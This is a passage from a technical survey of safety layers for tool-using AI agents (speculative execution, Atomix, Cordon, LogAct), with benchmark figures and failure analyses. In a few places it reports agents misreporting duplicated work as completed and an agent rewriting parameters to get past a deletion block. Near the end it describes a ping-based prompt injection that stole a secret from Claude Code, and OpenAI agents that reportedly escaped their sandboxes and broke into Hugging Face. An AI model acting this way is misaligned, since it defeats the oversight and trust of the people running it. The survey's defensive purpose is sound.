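| SWE-Marathon (long programming projects) | 18 | 24% | 1.27× | 21% |

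Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached a six-hour limit, so the comparison for those tasks uses the time taken to reach the same number of tool results. The 1.27 figure is an arithmetic mean, which a few large gains raise; the geometric mean is 1.24. Yu and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system, PASTE, which starts only the next action and only if it has no side effects. PASTE reached 1.16 on the same tasks.

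If speculation hides only tool time, a task that spends a fraction $f$ of its time in tools can speed up by at most a factor of $1/(1-f)$. One project that spent 74% of its time in tools ran 2.07 times as fast, while another that spent 3.6% ran 1.03 times as fast. TomasuLLM used about 2.1 seconds of extra computing for each second it saved, close to the ratio in the worked example. This tradeoff may suit a person waiting for one answer, but a company running many agents could use the same hardware to run more agents.

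### The audit of 4,010 records

The danger in this design is a false accept, where a draft passes the checks even though a normal run would have given a different result. Yu and colleagues sampled one in ten calls from the SWE-Marathon runs and found no false accepts in the 4,010 validation records. They put the 95% upper bound on the rate at 0.075%. The longest project involved 7,677 actions, so if the system had reused a draft for every one, a rate at that bound would still mean almost six wrong results.

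The audit's records come from the system's own journals, so the audit could also miss a dependency that the system's tracing missed. Yu and colleagues therefore planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a clock reading in a tool's output or a file read by an untraced process. The checks rejected 13 of these drafts, and the system made the other seven wait or refused to run them early. This is good evidence that the system handles the kinds of fault they planted, but they didn't test other kinds.

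### What "lossless" covers

Ye and colleagues call their main method lossless, meaning that the outcome is no worse than if the same agent had worked one step at a time. The system checks guesses only against the slow path, so it can repeat the slow path's mistakes. Suppose two customers in the address task have the same name and the actor picks the wrong one. The system discards the speculator's guess if it is the right customer, and if it is the same wrong customer, the system confirms it and makes the mistake sooner. Agreement is also weak evidence that either model is right, particularly when both are versions of the same model, as in the chess test.

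TomasuLLM's results show the same limit. The agent solved an average of 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks both with and without speculation, so speculation left its failure rate unchanged. The 95% margin was 4.3 percentage points either way, so a small difference is possible.

*LEAP* (2026), another speculative system, states two further conditions for matching the slow path exactly. The authoritative model's output must depend only on the text it receives, not on other requests the server is processing at the same time. A tool's result must depend only on the request and the state of the environment. A stock price fetched ten seconds early can break the second condition even if no file has changed. *AOSpec* compares file-system versions before reusing an early result, and its guarantee excludes inputs and effects outside the file system.

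Some designs don't require drafted steps to match the strong model's own choices exactly. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weak model drafts several steps and a strong model judges whether they are sound. Since many tasks have several valid solutions, the strong model can accept a route it would not have chosen. This keeps more of the drafted work, but the outcome depends on how well the strong model reviews the draft, and may differ from what it would have done alone.

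### What a discarded guess leaves behind

A lossless result doesn't account for the effects of requests the system made and then abandoned. Ye and colleagues list web searches and email lookups among the calls that usually have no externally visible side effects, but a web search discloses the query to the search company. Since any disclosure counts as an effect, the commit point for an outside search is when the agent sends it, even if the agent never uses the answer.

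*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. A speculative agent runs the search it needs, on tenant law, along with unneeded searches for free apartments, eviction law and personal loan rates. The user receives an ordinary answer, but outside companies now hold records suggesting that someone is facing eviction and short of money.

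One test measured how much an agent's speculative requests reveal to an outside provider. Claude Opus 4.7 was shown only the requests the provider would see and asked to pick the sensitive topic behind each of 30 hand-written tasks. It succeeded 44% of the time when the agent sent only the requests it used, and 97% of the time when the agent also sent speculative ones. The rate stayed at 97% when speculation was limited to read-only tools or when records were cleaned up afterwards. It fell to 53% when requests were rewritten in more general terms before being sent, and to 42% when speculative requests were answered from a local source. In another test, with 150 tasks and plans written by a model, the rates were much lower, at about 10% with unrestricted speculation and 3% with rewriting. Rewriting and local answers were again the most effective protections.

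Money spent on wrong guesses can be just as hard to recover. If a search costs one cent and 60% of guesses are wrong, 1,000 searches run before confirmation waste $6.

Commercial voice assistants already take these risks. They often start work before confirming that the user has finished speaking, because a delay of more than about a second feels unnatural. Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation* explains that its agent holds back the spoken reply until the user's turn is confirmed but runs tools immediately by default. If a user says "that's all I need" and then asks for a person, the agent may already have hung up. The software can mark the tool call as cancelled, but the phone call has still ended. Developers can prevent this with a setting that makes a particular tool wait for confirmation.

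In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) choose the safer default. They label each tool by hand and delay calls to any tool that changes something until the user has finished and the agent has stopped revising its plan. With large commercial models, their agents still ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a minor loss of accuracy.

An agent can also act before a safety check finishes. In OpenAI's software for building agents, checks on the user's input run alongside the agent by default, so the agent may use tools before a check fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

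## Atomix: deciding when a tool's effects become final

Speculative agents stay safe largely by keeping consequential calls out of the provisional layer, but some tasks consist mostly of such calls. An agent that books a trip may have to reserve a flight before it knows whether it can get a hotel. Atomix, a system from Mohammadi and colleagues, handles such a task as a transaction. It sits between the agent and its tools, records what each call reads and changes, and decides later when the changes become final.

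### One trip, booked and abandoned

Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car, and then email the traveller a confirmation. Atomix takes the task through four stages:

1. Execute. Each call passes through an adapter, a short piece of code for that tool. The adapter lists the resources the call touches, such as the company's travel budget, and states what kind of effect the call has and how to undo it. The three companies receive their bookings at once, but Atomix holds the email back.
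2. Seal. After the agent's last call, Atomix closes the list of resources and effects. Nothing can join the transaction after that, so it is settled which effects must stand or fall together.
3. Frontier check. Another agent may be spending from the same budget. Atomix waits until no earlier work on any of the listed resources can still arrive.
4. Settle. Atomix accepts the three bookings as final and releases the email.

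Suppose the agent sends all three bookings at the same time and the airline rejects the flight. The transaction aborts, so Atomix cancels the car and the hotel, most recent first, and discards the email, which nobody has seen. The agent can then try again in a new transaction. If each tool's effects had become final when it returned, the traveller would still have a hotel room and a car but no flight.

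The abort does not return everything to its earlier state. The hotel received a booking and then a cancellation, and may have turned away another guest in between. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this a phantom compensation, in which the system withdraws its own effect but somebody else's reaction to it remains. The only way to prevent this is to hide the effect from outsiders until it is final.

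### What happens to each kind of effect

Atomix sorts effects into four classes, which determine what it does when a transaction commits or aborts.

| Class | Example | While the agent works | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | An entry in the company's travel calendar | Holds it back | Applies it | Discards it |
| Reversible | A hotel room with free cancellation | Lets it happen | Accepts it as final | Runs the compensation |
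| Reversible with cost | A car with a cancellation fee | Lets it happen | Accepts it as final | Runs the compensation, but the fee remains |
| Irreversible and gated | The confirmation email | Holds it back | Sends it | Never sends it |

So there are really two treatments. Atomix either holds an effect back or lets it happen and keeps a way to undo it.

When an effect is held back, the agent cannot see its result. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Gating the flight would have prevented this, provided the agent could get a price quote without buying anything. An agent that negotiates has no such option, because it has to send an offer to learn how the other side reacts.

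It is also debatable whether effects should be classified by reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a similar set of classes and treats reversibility as the property that determines how far an agent can still change course. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no single scale captures all the information a system needs. For example, increments to a counter can run in any order but a repeated one makes the total wrong, whereas deleting a record twice is harmless but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after an edit. Atomix partly accommodates this, since its adapters also supply the list of resources and a key for recognising repeated calls.

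### The commit rule

Atomix gives every transaction a number, its epoch, which fixes its place in the order. Every resource has a frontier, which shows how far the work on it has progressed. A frontier of 8 means that no work from an epoch before 8 can still arrive. If transaction $T$ has epoch $e(T)$ and touches the set of resources $S(T)$, it may commit only when

$$F(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in S(T),$$

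where $F(r)$ is the frontier of resource $r$. In words, every resource the transaction touched must have a frontier at least as late as the transaction's epoch.

Suppose a customer who has ordered two lamps sends one message asking to add one lamp and another asking to add two more. Agent A handles the first request in epoch 7, and agent B handles the second in epoch 8. Both agents read the order while the quantity is still two, so A plans to write three and B plans to write four. Without coordination, B might write four and A might then replace it with three, although the correct quantity is five.

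Under the commit rule, the order's frontier is 7, so B has to wait even if it finishes first. A commits and writes three, and the frontier moves to 8. The rule now allows B to commit, but B's plan depends on an outdated quantity. Atomix recorded B's read and detects that the order has since changed, so it restarts B. B then reads three and writes five.

The rule therefore needs the check on reads to prevent stale writes. That check is close to Kung and Robinson's validation phase, which would have produced the correct total without a frontier. The frontier adds a fixed order for commits. If the customer had asked for three lamps and then corrected this to four, validation alone could let the correction commit first. The older request would then fail its check, run again, and change the quantity back to three.

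Mohammadi and colleagues tested the parts separately with four agents whose tasks overlapped, in 100 runs. The complete system broke none of the task's rules. It broke an average of 4.8 per run when it did not record reads, and 4.9 when it recorded them but did not restart outdated work. Replacing the separate frontiers with one for the whole workflow kept the results correct but made each task wait 113 milliseconds on average. That wait grows with the number of agents. With 64 agents working on unrelated resources, a single global lock added 2.4 seconds per task, while separate frontiers added no delay.

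Atomix works correctly only if each frontier moves at the right time, and it relies on the software that runs the agents to report when work is complete. In tests, all 200 transactions committed out of order when the frontier moved too early, and all 200 were blocked when it never moved. An agent that crashes without reporting could presumably hold up all the agents behind it.

Atomix must also recognise when two calls touch the same resource. In 28 test cases with conflicting calls, some of which used different names for the same resource, comparing the names as plain text missed 12 conflicts. Atomix converts names to a standard form before comparing them, and it missed none.

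### How much it helps when tools fail

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery on 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks: WebArena (websites), OSWorld (a desktop computer) and τ-bench (customer-service conversations with a simulated user). Each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. The comparison included checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and tries again.

| Method | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
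|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Compensation, without frontiers or retries | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Immediate effects, without transactions | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large gap in the table is mostly arithmetic. If a task has ten steps and no retries, the chance that every step succeeds is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 2.8\%.$$

With up to three retries, a step fails only if four attempts in a row fail, which has a probability of $0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$. The chance of completing all ten steps is therefore about 92%. The two methods at the bottom of the table could not retry, so their scores mainly show that an agent needs to be able to retry. In a simulated test, a version of Atomix with retries and compensation but no frontiers finished 93% of tasks, compared with 90% for the full system. Frontiers evidently do little for recovery,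 which is unsurprising with only one agent.

Checkpoint replay is the more informative comparison, and it tied with Atomix on WebArena and OSWorld. Atomix beat it by 12.5 percentage points on τ-bench, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Atomix adds about 8 microseconds of processing per step, which is negligible because tool calls typically take 0.1 to 10 seconds.

### Emails that should not have gone out

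A success rate does not show whether an agent sent the customer something it shouldn't have, so an earlier test counted emails. Across 600 runs that should each have produced two emails, replay sent 1,351 that should have been held, including 151 duplicates from repeating work after a restore. Without any transactions, every email went out immediately, and 1,200 were sent that should have been held.

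A later test used 500 transactions that each aborted for one of five reasons: a tool failed, the agent abandoned a speculative branch, the data the agent had read went out of date, a validator vetoed the commit, or a call timed out. An email counted as leaked if it was sent despite the abort.

| Method | Leaked emails, out of 500 | Reasons for the abort that led to leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | None |
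| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | None |
| Locks with a write-ahead log and rollback | 0 | None |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Atomix with the email misclassified | 300 | Abandoned branch, outdated data, timeout |
| Saga compensation | 400 | All except the veto |
| No transactions | 500 | All |

For any given abort reason, each method leaked either every time or never. The totals therefore reflect the mix of reasons in the test, and a real system whose aborts mostly came from timeouts would have quite different rates. The test does establish why each failure happened. A saga sends the email when it reaches that step and has no compensating action for it if a later step fails.

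Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero. The first, try-confirm-cancel, gives each tool separate code for reserving something, confirming it and cancelling it. The second locks the data, logs each change and holds back irreversible effects using an explicit rule for each tool. Try-confirm-cancel also performed about as well as Atomix in a combined test, where GPT-4o-mini ran between each read and write and 10% of operations had a fault. It finished 28 of 30 runs cleanly, compared with 27 for Atomix, 24 for sagas and 22 for checkpoint replay.

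Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is easier to connect to new tools. It needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the locking design. But its shared core is larger, at 500 lines compared with 115 and 168. By these figures, Atomix needs less code overall than try-confirm-cancel once there are 12 tools, and less than the locking design once there are 26. The prototype has 20 tools, so it needs less code than try-confirm-cancel would, but more than the locking design. These results are good evidence for holding irreversible effects back until commit, but much weaker evidence that systems have to do it the way Atomix does.

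### When the label is wrong

Atomix relies on the adapter's label to identify an email as irreversible. If the label is wrong, the email is sent too early, and 300 of the 500 emails leaked this way. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested other adapter mistakes, over 200 trials each. An adapter that listed too few resources caused 66 violations of the task's rules. One with no compensation left 35 effects that the system could not undo, though it raised an alert. Listing too many resources was the only safe mistake, because it just makes transactions wait for each other unnecessarily.

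Tools rarely come with these labels. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface that lets publishers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. Trofimov and Novikov collected these marks for 98,291 tools on public servers in July 2026. The "destructive" mark applies only to tools that can change things, and just 12.9% of all the tools carried it in a form that applied. Publishers described 3.1% as destructive. Nobody enforces the marks, and they don't include how to undo a call or whether a system can hold one back, so for now somebody has to write and check each adapter by hand.

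Compensation can fail even when the label is correct. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at a rate of 30%, 43 of 600 transactions left some effects in place. Atomix reported all 43 as unresolved, so a person could deal with them. With this reporting switched off, the system wrongly marked 36 transactions as clean.

Adapters also protect only the calls that pass through them. If an agent can run its own code and has the password to a mail account, it can send an email directly, and Atomix can't hold it back. The prototype leaves passwords and permissions to whoever installs it. To prevent this, an operator must make sure that only the adapter can reach the mail service.

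### When nobody knows whether the email went out

Releasing an effect can go wrong. Suppose the trip commits and Atomix passes the email to the mail service, but the connection times out. The email may have been sent, may have failed, or may still be on its way. Atomix attaches an idempotency key to each effect so that it can skip any it has already applied. When Mohammadi and colleagues killed the program at four points, 50 times each, Atomix never produced a duplicate effect. They tested only a single program with a local database, and do not claim the same for a system spread over several machines.

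With an outside service, the key works only if the service checks it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows in which the reply to a successful write was lost. Retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. Adding keys to every write reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. In those three workflows, the keys eliminated duplicates.

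Better models solve part of the problem. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services. When the write had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the strongest models checked for the effect before retrying, and duplicated it in 0.5% of cases. But when the original request was still on its way, they found nothing, retried, and caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

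Li proves that no amount of checking can fix the second situation. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within a time $T$ after a timeout, and a sent email takes a time $\lambda$ to appear in the "Sent" folder. If the original request never ran, the agent has to send the email again within $T$. Now suppose the request did survive but runs only after a delay

$$\delta > T + \lambda.$$

Everything the agent can see up to time $T$ is the same as before, so it sends the email again, and the customer eventually gets two. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

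Where a service offers neither a key nor a reliable way to look up the result, every choice carries a risk. Retrying may duplicate the effect, committing may leave it missing, and issuing a refund may return money that nobody paid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a planning problem. Its planner keeps a list of all possible outcomes and blocks any action that would be unsafe in any of them. From the remaining actions, it recommends looking again, waiting, continuing with other parts of the task, or handing over to a person. With these recommendations, two locally run models reached a confirmed safe completion in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence. However, the planner needs the complete list of possible outcomes in advance, which a company would rarely have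 for someone else's service.

### Two irreversible effects

Suppose the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable, so Atomix holds back both purchases until commit. It then has to make one purchase before the other. If it buys the flight first and the hotel turns out to be full, it can neither complete the trip nor undo the flight purchase. A crash between the two purchases could also leave the traveller with only the flight.

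Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Trofimov and Novikov argue that it applies to any system that works from outside the tools. Two-phase commit would avoid the problem, but only if both companies took part. Some travel companies offer something close to its "ready" state, a hold that expires unless the customer confirms it. Otherwise, Atomix can only record that part of the transaction committed.

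The order of release still matters. Suppose the flight purchase succeeds 99% of the time and the hotel purchase 90%, independently. Buying the flight first leaves the traveller with only a flight in $0.99 \times 0.10 = 9.9\%$ of cases. Buying the hotel first leaves them with only a hotel in $0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.9\%$. Releasing the less reliable effect first is therefore much safer, if an unwanted flight and an unwanted hotel booking cost about the same.

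### Correctly settled, wrongly booked

Atomix relies on its users to attach checks that catch wrong actions. Without such a check, it would commit three bookings even if they were in the wrong city. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested 22 transactions with invalid content, Atomix committed all 22 without a check and none with one.

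## Cordon: checking a whole task before its effects are released

Atomix commits whatever content an agent produces unless its user attaches a check. Cordon, a system from Chen and colleagues, makes the check part of the commit. It holds back a task's lasting effects until the agent has finished, traces how each came about, and then decides whether to release them.

### A leak made of acceptable steps

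Chen and colleagues describe an agent that diagnoses an outage. It reads the application's logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on call. The logs contain an API key, which works like a password for a program. If the key gets into the summary, it can get into the message too. The agent has to read the logs, summarising them is routine, and the engineers expect a message, so there is no obvious reason for a check that looks at one call at a time to block any of these steps.

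A filter on outgoing messages might catch the key, but it could miss one that the agent has encoded or described in other words. The general argument is that a check cannot separate a harmful task from a harmless one if the part it inspects is the same in both. For example, a call that posts a 40-character code to Slack looks the same whether the code came from a public build record or a password file, so a check can only tell the two apart by using the earlier steps.

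Work on other systems supports checking whole tasks. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for scientific agents, was tested on tasks where a monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the full sequence unsafe. A check on the sequence caught 78.8% of these tasks overall, but only 64.3% in information science, perhaps because the check was designed for laboratory work and data leaks follow different patterns. *Mind the GAP* (2026) evaluates calls separately and acknowledges the limits of doing so. An agent might query a patient list and a medication database, neither of which is forbidden, and combine the answers into restricted information.

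### The outage task as a semantic transaction

A semantic transaction groups everything that one task reads, produces, changes and tries to send. Cordon sits at the point where the agent's software passes calls to tools, and handles the outage task like this:

1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon allows this and registers the result as an object it can refer to later.
2. The agent summarises the logs. Cordon registers the summary and records a link from the logs to it.
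3. The agent writes the note. Cordon puts the file in shadow state, a private version of the workspace. The agent can read the note back, but nobody else can see it.
4. The agent sends the Slack message. Cordon places it in an outbox with its destination, its link to the summary, and any approval it needs.
5. Cordon validates the whole task. It follows the links from the message back to the logs and checks whether this channel may receive information derived from a secret. If not, it discards the note and cancels the message.

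The links form a lineage graph. A link from one object to another means that the first influenced the second, whether through copying, summarising, decoding or a decision. The summary therefore counts as derived from the secret even if the key no longer appears in it. Atomix also records what an agent reads but uses the record to detect outdated data, whereas Cordon uses its record to trace where content came from.

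Cordon validates a task against nine rules. One forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, and another forbids using untrusted material to justify a change to a sensitive file without validation. Others require the agent's permissions to stay within the task and Cordon to keep a lasting record of every decision.

### The commit condition and approvals

Chen and colleagues state the condition for committing a transaction $T$ as

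$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D).$$

Here $E$ is the set of external effects, $W$ and $D$ are the local writes and deletions, and the constraints $C_t$ are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time $t$. Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies the current constraints, every external effect is still unreleased, and Cordon can still undo every local change. The constraints can change during the task. For example, if an engineer withdraws the agent's permission to post in the channel after the agent has drafted its message, the message should fail validation.

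Cordon can apply the local changes in a single step, but it has to release external effects separately.

Some effects need a person's approval. Under Cordon's rules, each approval covers one action in one transaction, with one destination and one time window. Permission to post the summary to the on-call channel does not cover posting it to another channel, or posting a different summary tomorrow. This prevents an agent or attacker from reusing an approval for something else.

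*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate that ties each approval to the session and the tool's exact arguments. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses, and repeated requests to the same target need a new one. AGATE accepts approvals only from the agent software's approval mechanism. In one test with no tools permitted in advance, a file in the agent's memory falsely stated that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely, and AGATE denied the refund request. The drawback of exact matching is that the agent has to ask again if it changes even one word of an approved message.

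### What happens after a crash

Before committing, Cordon writes a manifest of the staged changes and pending effects. After a crash, its next step depends on the last state it recorded.

| State before the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of execution | Aborts automatically |
| Executing, with partial records | Requires manual review, because it cannot tell how far the commands got |
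| Validating | Validates again |
| About to commit | Finishes if the staged files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Keeps that outcome, but deals with any unfinished outbox entries |

A long task probably spends most of its time executing, so many crashes would require a person to sort them out.

Pending and cancelled messages in the outbox keep their status. Cordon resends a dispatched message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the message for audit or compensation. Richardson's transactional outbox instead resends a message when the outcome of the first attempt is uncertain. Cordon's approach suits a payment, but it could leave the on-call engineers without their message until someone reads the audit record.

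### Forty-five risky tasks

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk:

- writing to a sensitive file
- writing to a sensitive file through a command
- sending out a secret from the session
- using a command to send out something derived from a secret
- deleting many files at once

An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro without Cordon committed the harmful effect in all 45 cases. Adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 before commit, caught five only after it, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

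The 14 is a total across nine adapted defences, each tested separately on only five of the workflows. A company that used several together might have stopped more. The five late catches apparently all came from monitors that read the record after the task had finished, too late to stop anything.

In two cases that the paper describes in detail, Cordon caught the problem by checking the staged changes before they reached the real files, and did not need to trace a secret. In one, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. In the other, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Tracing matters most for the two types of risk in which a secret leaves the system, which account for 18 of the 45 workflows.

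The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows, adapted the competing defences, and used Cordon's own nine rules to define a violation. The test shows that Cordon enforces its rules, but it would not count a harm outside them. The 45 workflows also repeat five patterns. Even if they were independent random samples, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

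Every workflow was risky, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45. Two tests on ordinary tasks rule out the possibility that Cordon simply blocks everything. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent's success rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it. That difference could be a single task, since 35 and 36 successes out of 40 would give those percentages. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, the success rate was 100% with and without Cordon.

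False alarms are most likely when an agent has a good reason to reuse sensitive material, which ordinary benchmarks probably rarely test. Zhang and colleagues found that AGATE denied at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. AGATE works by matching copied text, so Cordon's rate could be quite different, but Cordon may also raise false alarms on legitimate reports, since these repeat what their authors have read.

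### Rollback, speed and waiting for approval

Chen and colleagues measured rollback by scripting five failures and running each three times. They compared Cordon with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The times below are medians. Full recovery includes the failed step, the rollback and a check that work can resume.

| Method | Rollback | Full recovery | Leftover differences | Resumed correctly |
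|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The simpler Git methods leave behind new files that Git was not tracking. A cleanup step removes most of these, but it failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon undoes changes fastest but takes longest overall, because it does most of its bookkeeping in advance, which adds time even to tasks that never fail.

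Cordon's effect on task time depends on approvals. The 45 workflows averaged 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With it, they averaged 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request, 31.1 with a mixture of answers, and 23.6 when the approver rejected every request. Excluding waiting time, Cordon was 25% to 28% faster than the plain agent. It also used 24% to 28% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

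Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to stopping unsafe runs early. That explanation best fits the runs where requests were rejected, but the runs with every request approved used the fewest tokens. Ordinary tasks have no unsafe run to stop, and Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the time excluding approvals, so it could well slow those tasks down.

The figures also imply that each approval in the accept-everything runs took only about 12 or 13 seconds. An engineer dealing with an outage might take much longer to check where a message came from, and the rest of the team would not receive it until then. Because approval releases the effect, a careless approver can undo the protection.

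### Tracing a secret through a paraphrase

Cordon can easily record that a command used a particular file. Determining which of ten sources influenced a paragraph the model wrote after reading them all is much harder. Cordon's rules require lineage to survive every transformation that preserves dependence, but Chen and colleagues do not explain how Cordon identifies the right links after a paraphrase.

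The cautious approach is to assume that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. *SPA* (2026) therefore treats a model's output as at least as confidential as its most sensitive input and no more trustworthy than its least trusted one. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), this is currently the only safe assumption, but it leads to "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label. In the outage task, once the agent had read the logs, even the message "I'm looking into it" would count as derived from the secret.

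*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this spread in teams of five agents. As tasks grew from 4 to 20 tool calls, sensitive labels spread further beyond the minimum the task required, unless agents that needed to communicate could do so directly. Confining sensitive tools to particular agents helped, but no design fully prevented the problem.

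Comparing texts produces fewer unnecessary links but misses real ones. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) explains that pattern matching misses information a model has derived from a record, while semantic similarity scores fail on short or restructured text. Zhang and colleagues saw text matching fail when an agent tried to permanently delete messages from a simulated mailbox. AGATE blocked one attempt, but the agent rewrote the parameters and a later deletion call got through.

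More elaborate methods do better. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) combined text matching, similarity in meaning, and a test of influence. The influence test covers cases where a source changes the agent's decision without leaving any of its text in the tool call, such as a web page that tells the agent to send its results to a stranger. The test replaces the page with neutral text and uses a model to judge whether the agent would still make the call. On the paper's own benchmark, the method found 75 of 85 flows whose detection depended mainly on similarity in meaning, and 37 of 40 whose detection depended on influence. It raised 16 false alarms in 200 scenarios with no flow.

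Cai and colleagues designed their method to audit tasks after they finish. Since Cordon keeps messages in an outbox, it could in principle run a similar analysis before releasing them. But the method missed about 12% of the flows that depended on similar meaning, so some secrets would still leak.

Another approach is to measure attention, the internal mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that a model can attend strongly to an input without using it, and that an input it barely attends to can still decide the output. Any method that removes links based on attention will therefore sometimes remove a real one. When set to miss about 1% of real links, their method removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. In a test on recorded agent runs, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real links.

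A small miss rate can add up over a long task. If each rewriting had an independent 3.9% chance of losing the link to a secret, then after five rewritings the chance of having lost it would be

$$1 - 0.961^5 \approx 18\%.$$

The real figure could be lower if the model still has access to the original logs, because the final message is then also linked directly to them.

A lineage graph needs a better source than the agent's own account of where content came from. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, including its own and a reconstruction of Cordon, on a few cases where an agent copies private content into a shared summary and then acts on it. Every system failed every case with all five models. GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring its source, so the check had no link to inspect. This is limited evidence against Cordon itself, because *MemTX* tested its own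 reconstruction on shared memory, which Cordon was not designed to protect.

### Tools that Cordon cannot observe

Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can detect. When a plugin does not expose what it changes, Cordon either rejects the call or records that the effect may have escaped. The record helps with later investigation but cannot undo the effect.

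An agent often needs a reply to a network request before it can continue, so the request cannot wait in the outbox. Cordon blocks commands from using the network by default. If a tool declares that it needs access, Cordon lets it contact a list of permitted addresses and records the traffic. These requests apparently leave before Cordon has validated the whole task, so the list is the main protection for them.

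Even a command that looks harmless can send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that used ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Claude Code could run ping without human approval. The agent followed instructions hidden in a file and put a secret into the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the secret to the attacker. Cordon's default network block would probably stop this attack.

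A permitted service can also act on the agent's behalf. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to exchange messages and reach the wider internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A runtime like Cordon could record each request to such a service as an ordinary package download without recording what the service did next.

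## LogAct: recording and voting on each action before it runs

Cordon checks a task after the agent has finished it, which works only if the task's effects can be delayed until then. An agent that restarts servers has to see how one restart went before it can choose the next step. LogAct, a design that Balakrishnan and colleagues built at Meta, checks each action separately. The agent writes each intended action to a shared log, and the executor may run it only after the required votes are also on the log. Only the text of a proposed action is provisional. Once the executor runs the action, LogAct can't cancel its effects by discarding a private copy or emptying an outbox.

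### One file deletion

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a large file, /tmp/export.csv. LogAct splits the agent into a driver that talks to the language model, voters that judge proposed actions, a decider that counts the votes, and an executor. They coordinate through the log, where each can write only certain types of entry.

| Stage | Type of entry | Who may write it | In this example |
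|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Policy | Administrators | One vote in favour is enough |
| Request | Mail | People and other agents | A request to free disk space |
| Inferring | Inference output, then intention | Driver | The model's reply, then the code that deletes the file |
| Voting | Vote | Voters | One in favour, one against |
| Deciding | Commit or abort | Decider | Commit |
| Executing | Result | Executor | A report that the file is gone |

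One voter is a fixed rule that allows the agent to delete only files whose names end in ".tmp", so it votes against. The other is a language model instructed to allow any deletion in the /tmp folder, so it votes in favour. Under the policy in the table, the decider writes a commit entry. If the policy required both voters to approve, the decider would write an abort entry, and the driver would ask the agent's model for a different plan. An administrator can also choose a policy that commits every action without a vote, so that LogAct only keeps a record.

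Logging adds little overhead. An agent took 30 seconds to write and run a small C program, and the language model accounted for most of that time. The log grew to about 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the agent's standing instructions.

### Why a restarted agent cannot replay its log

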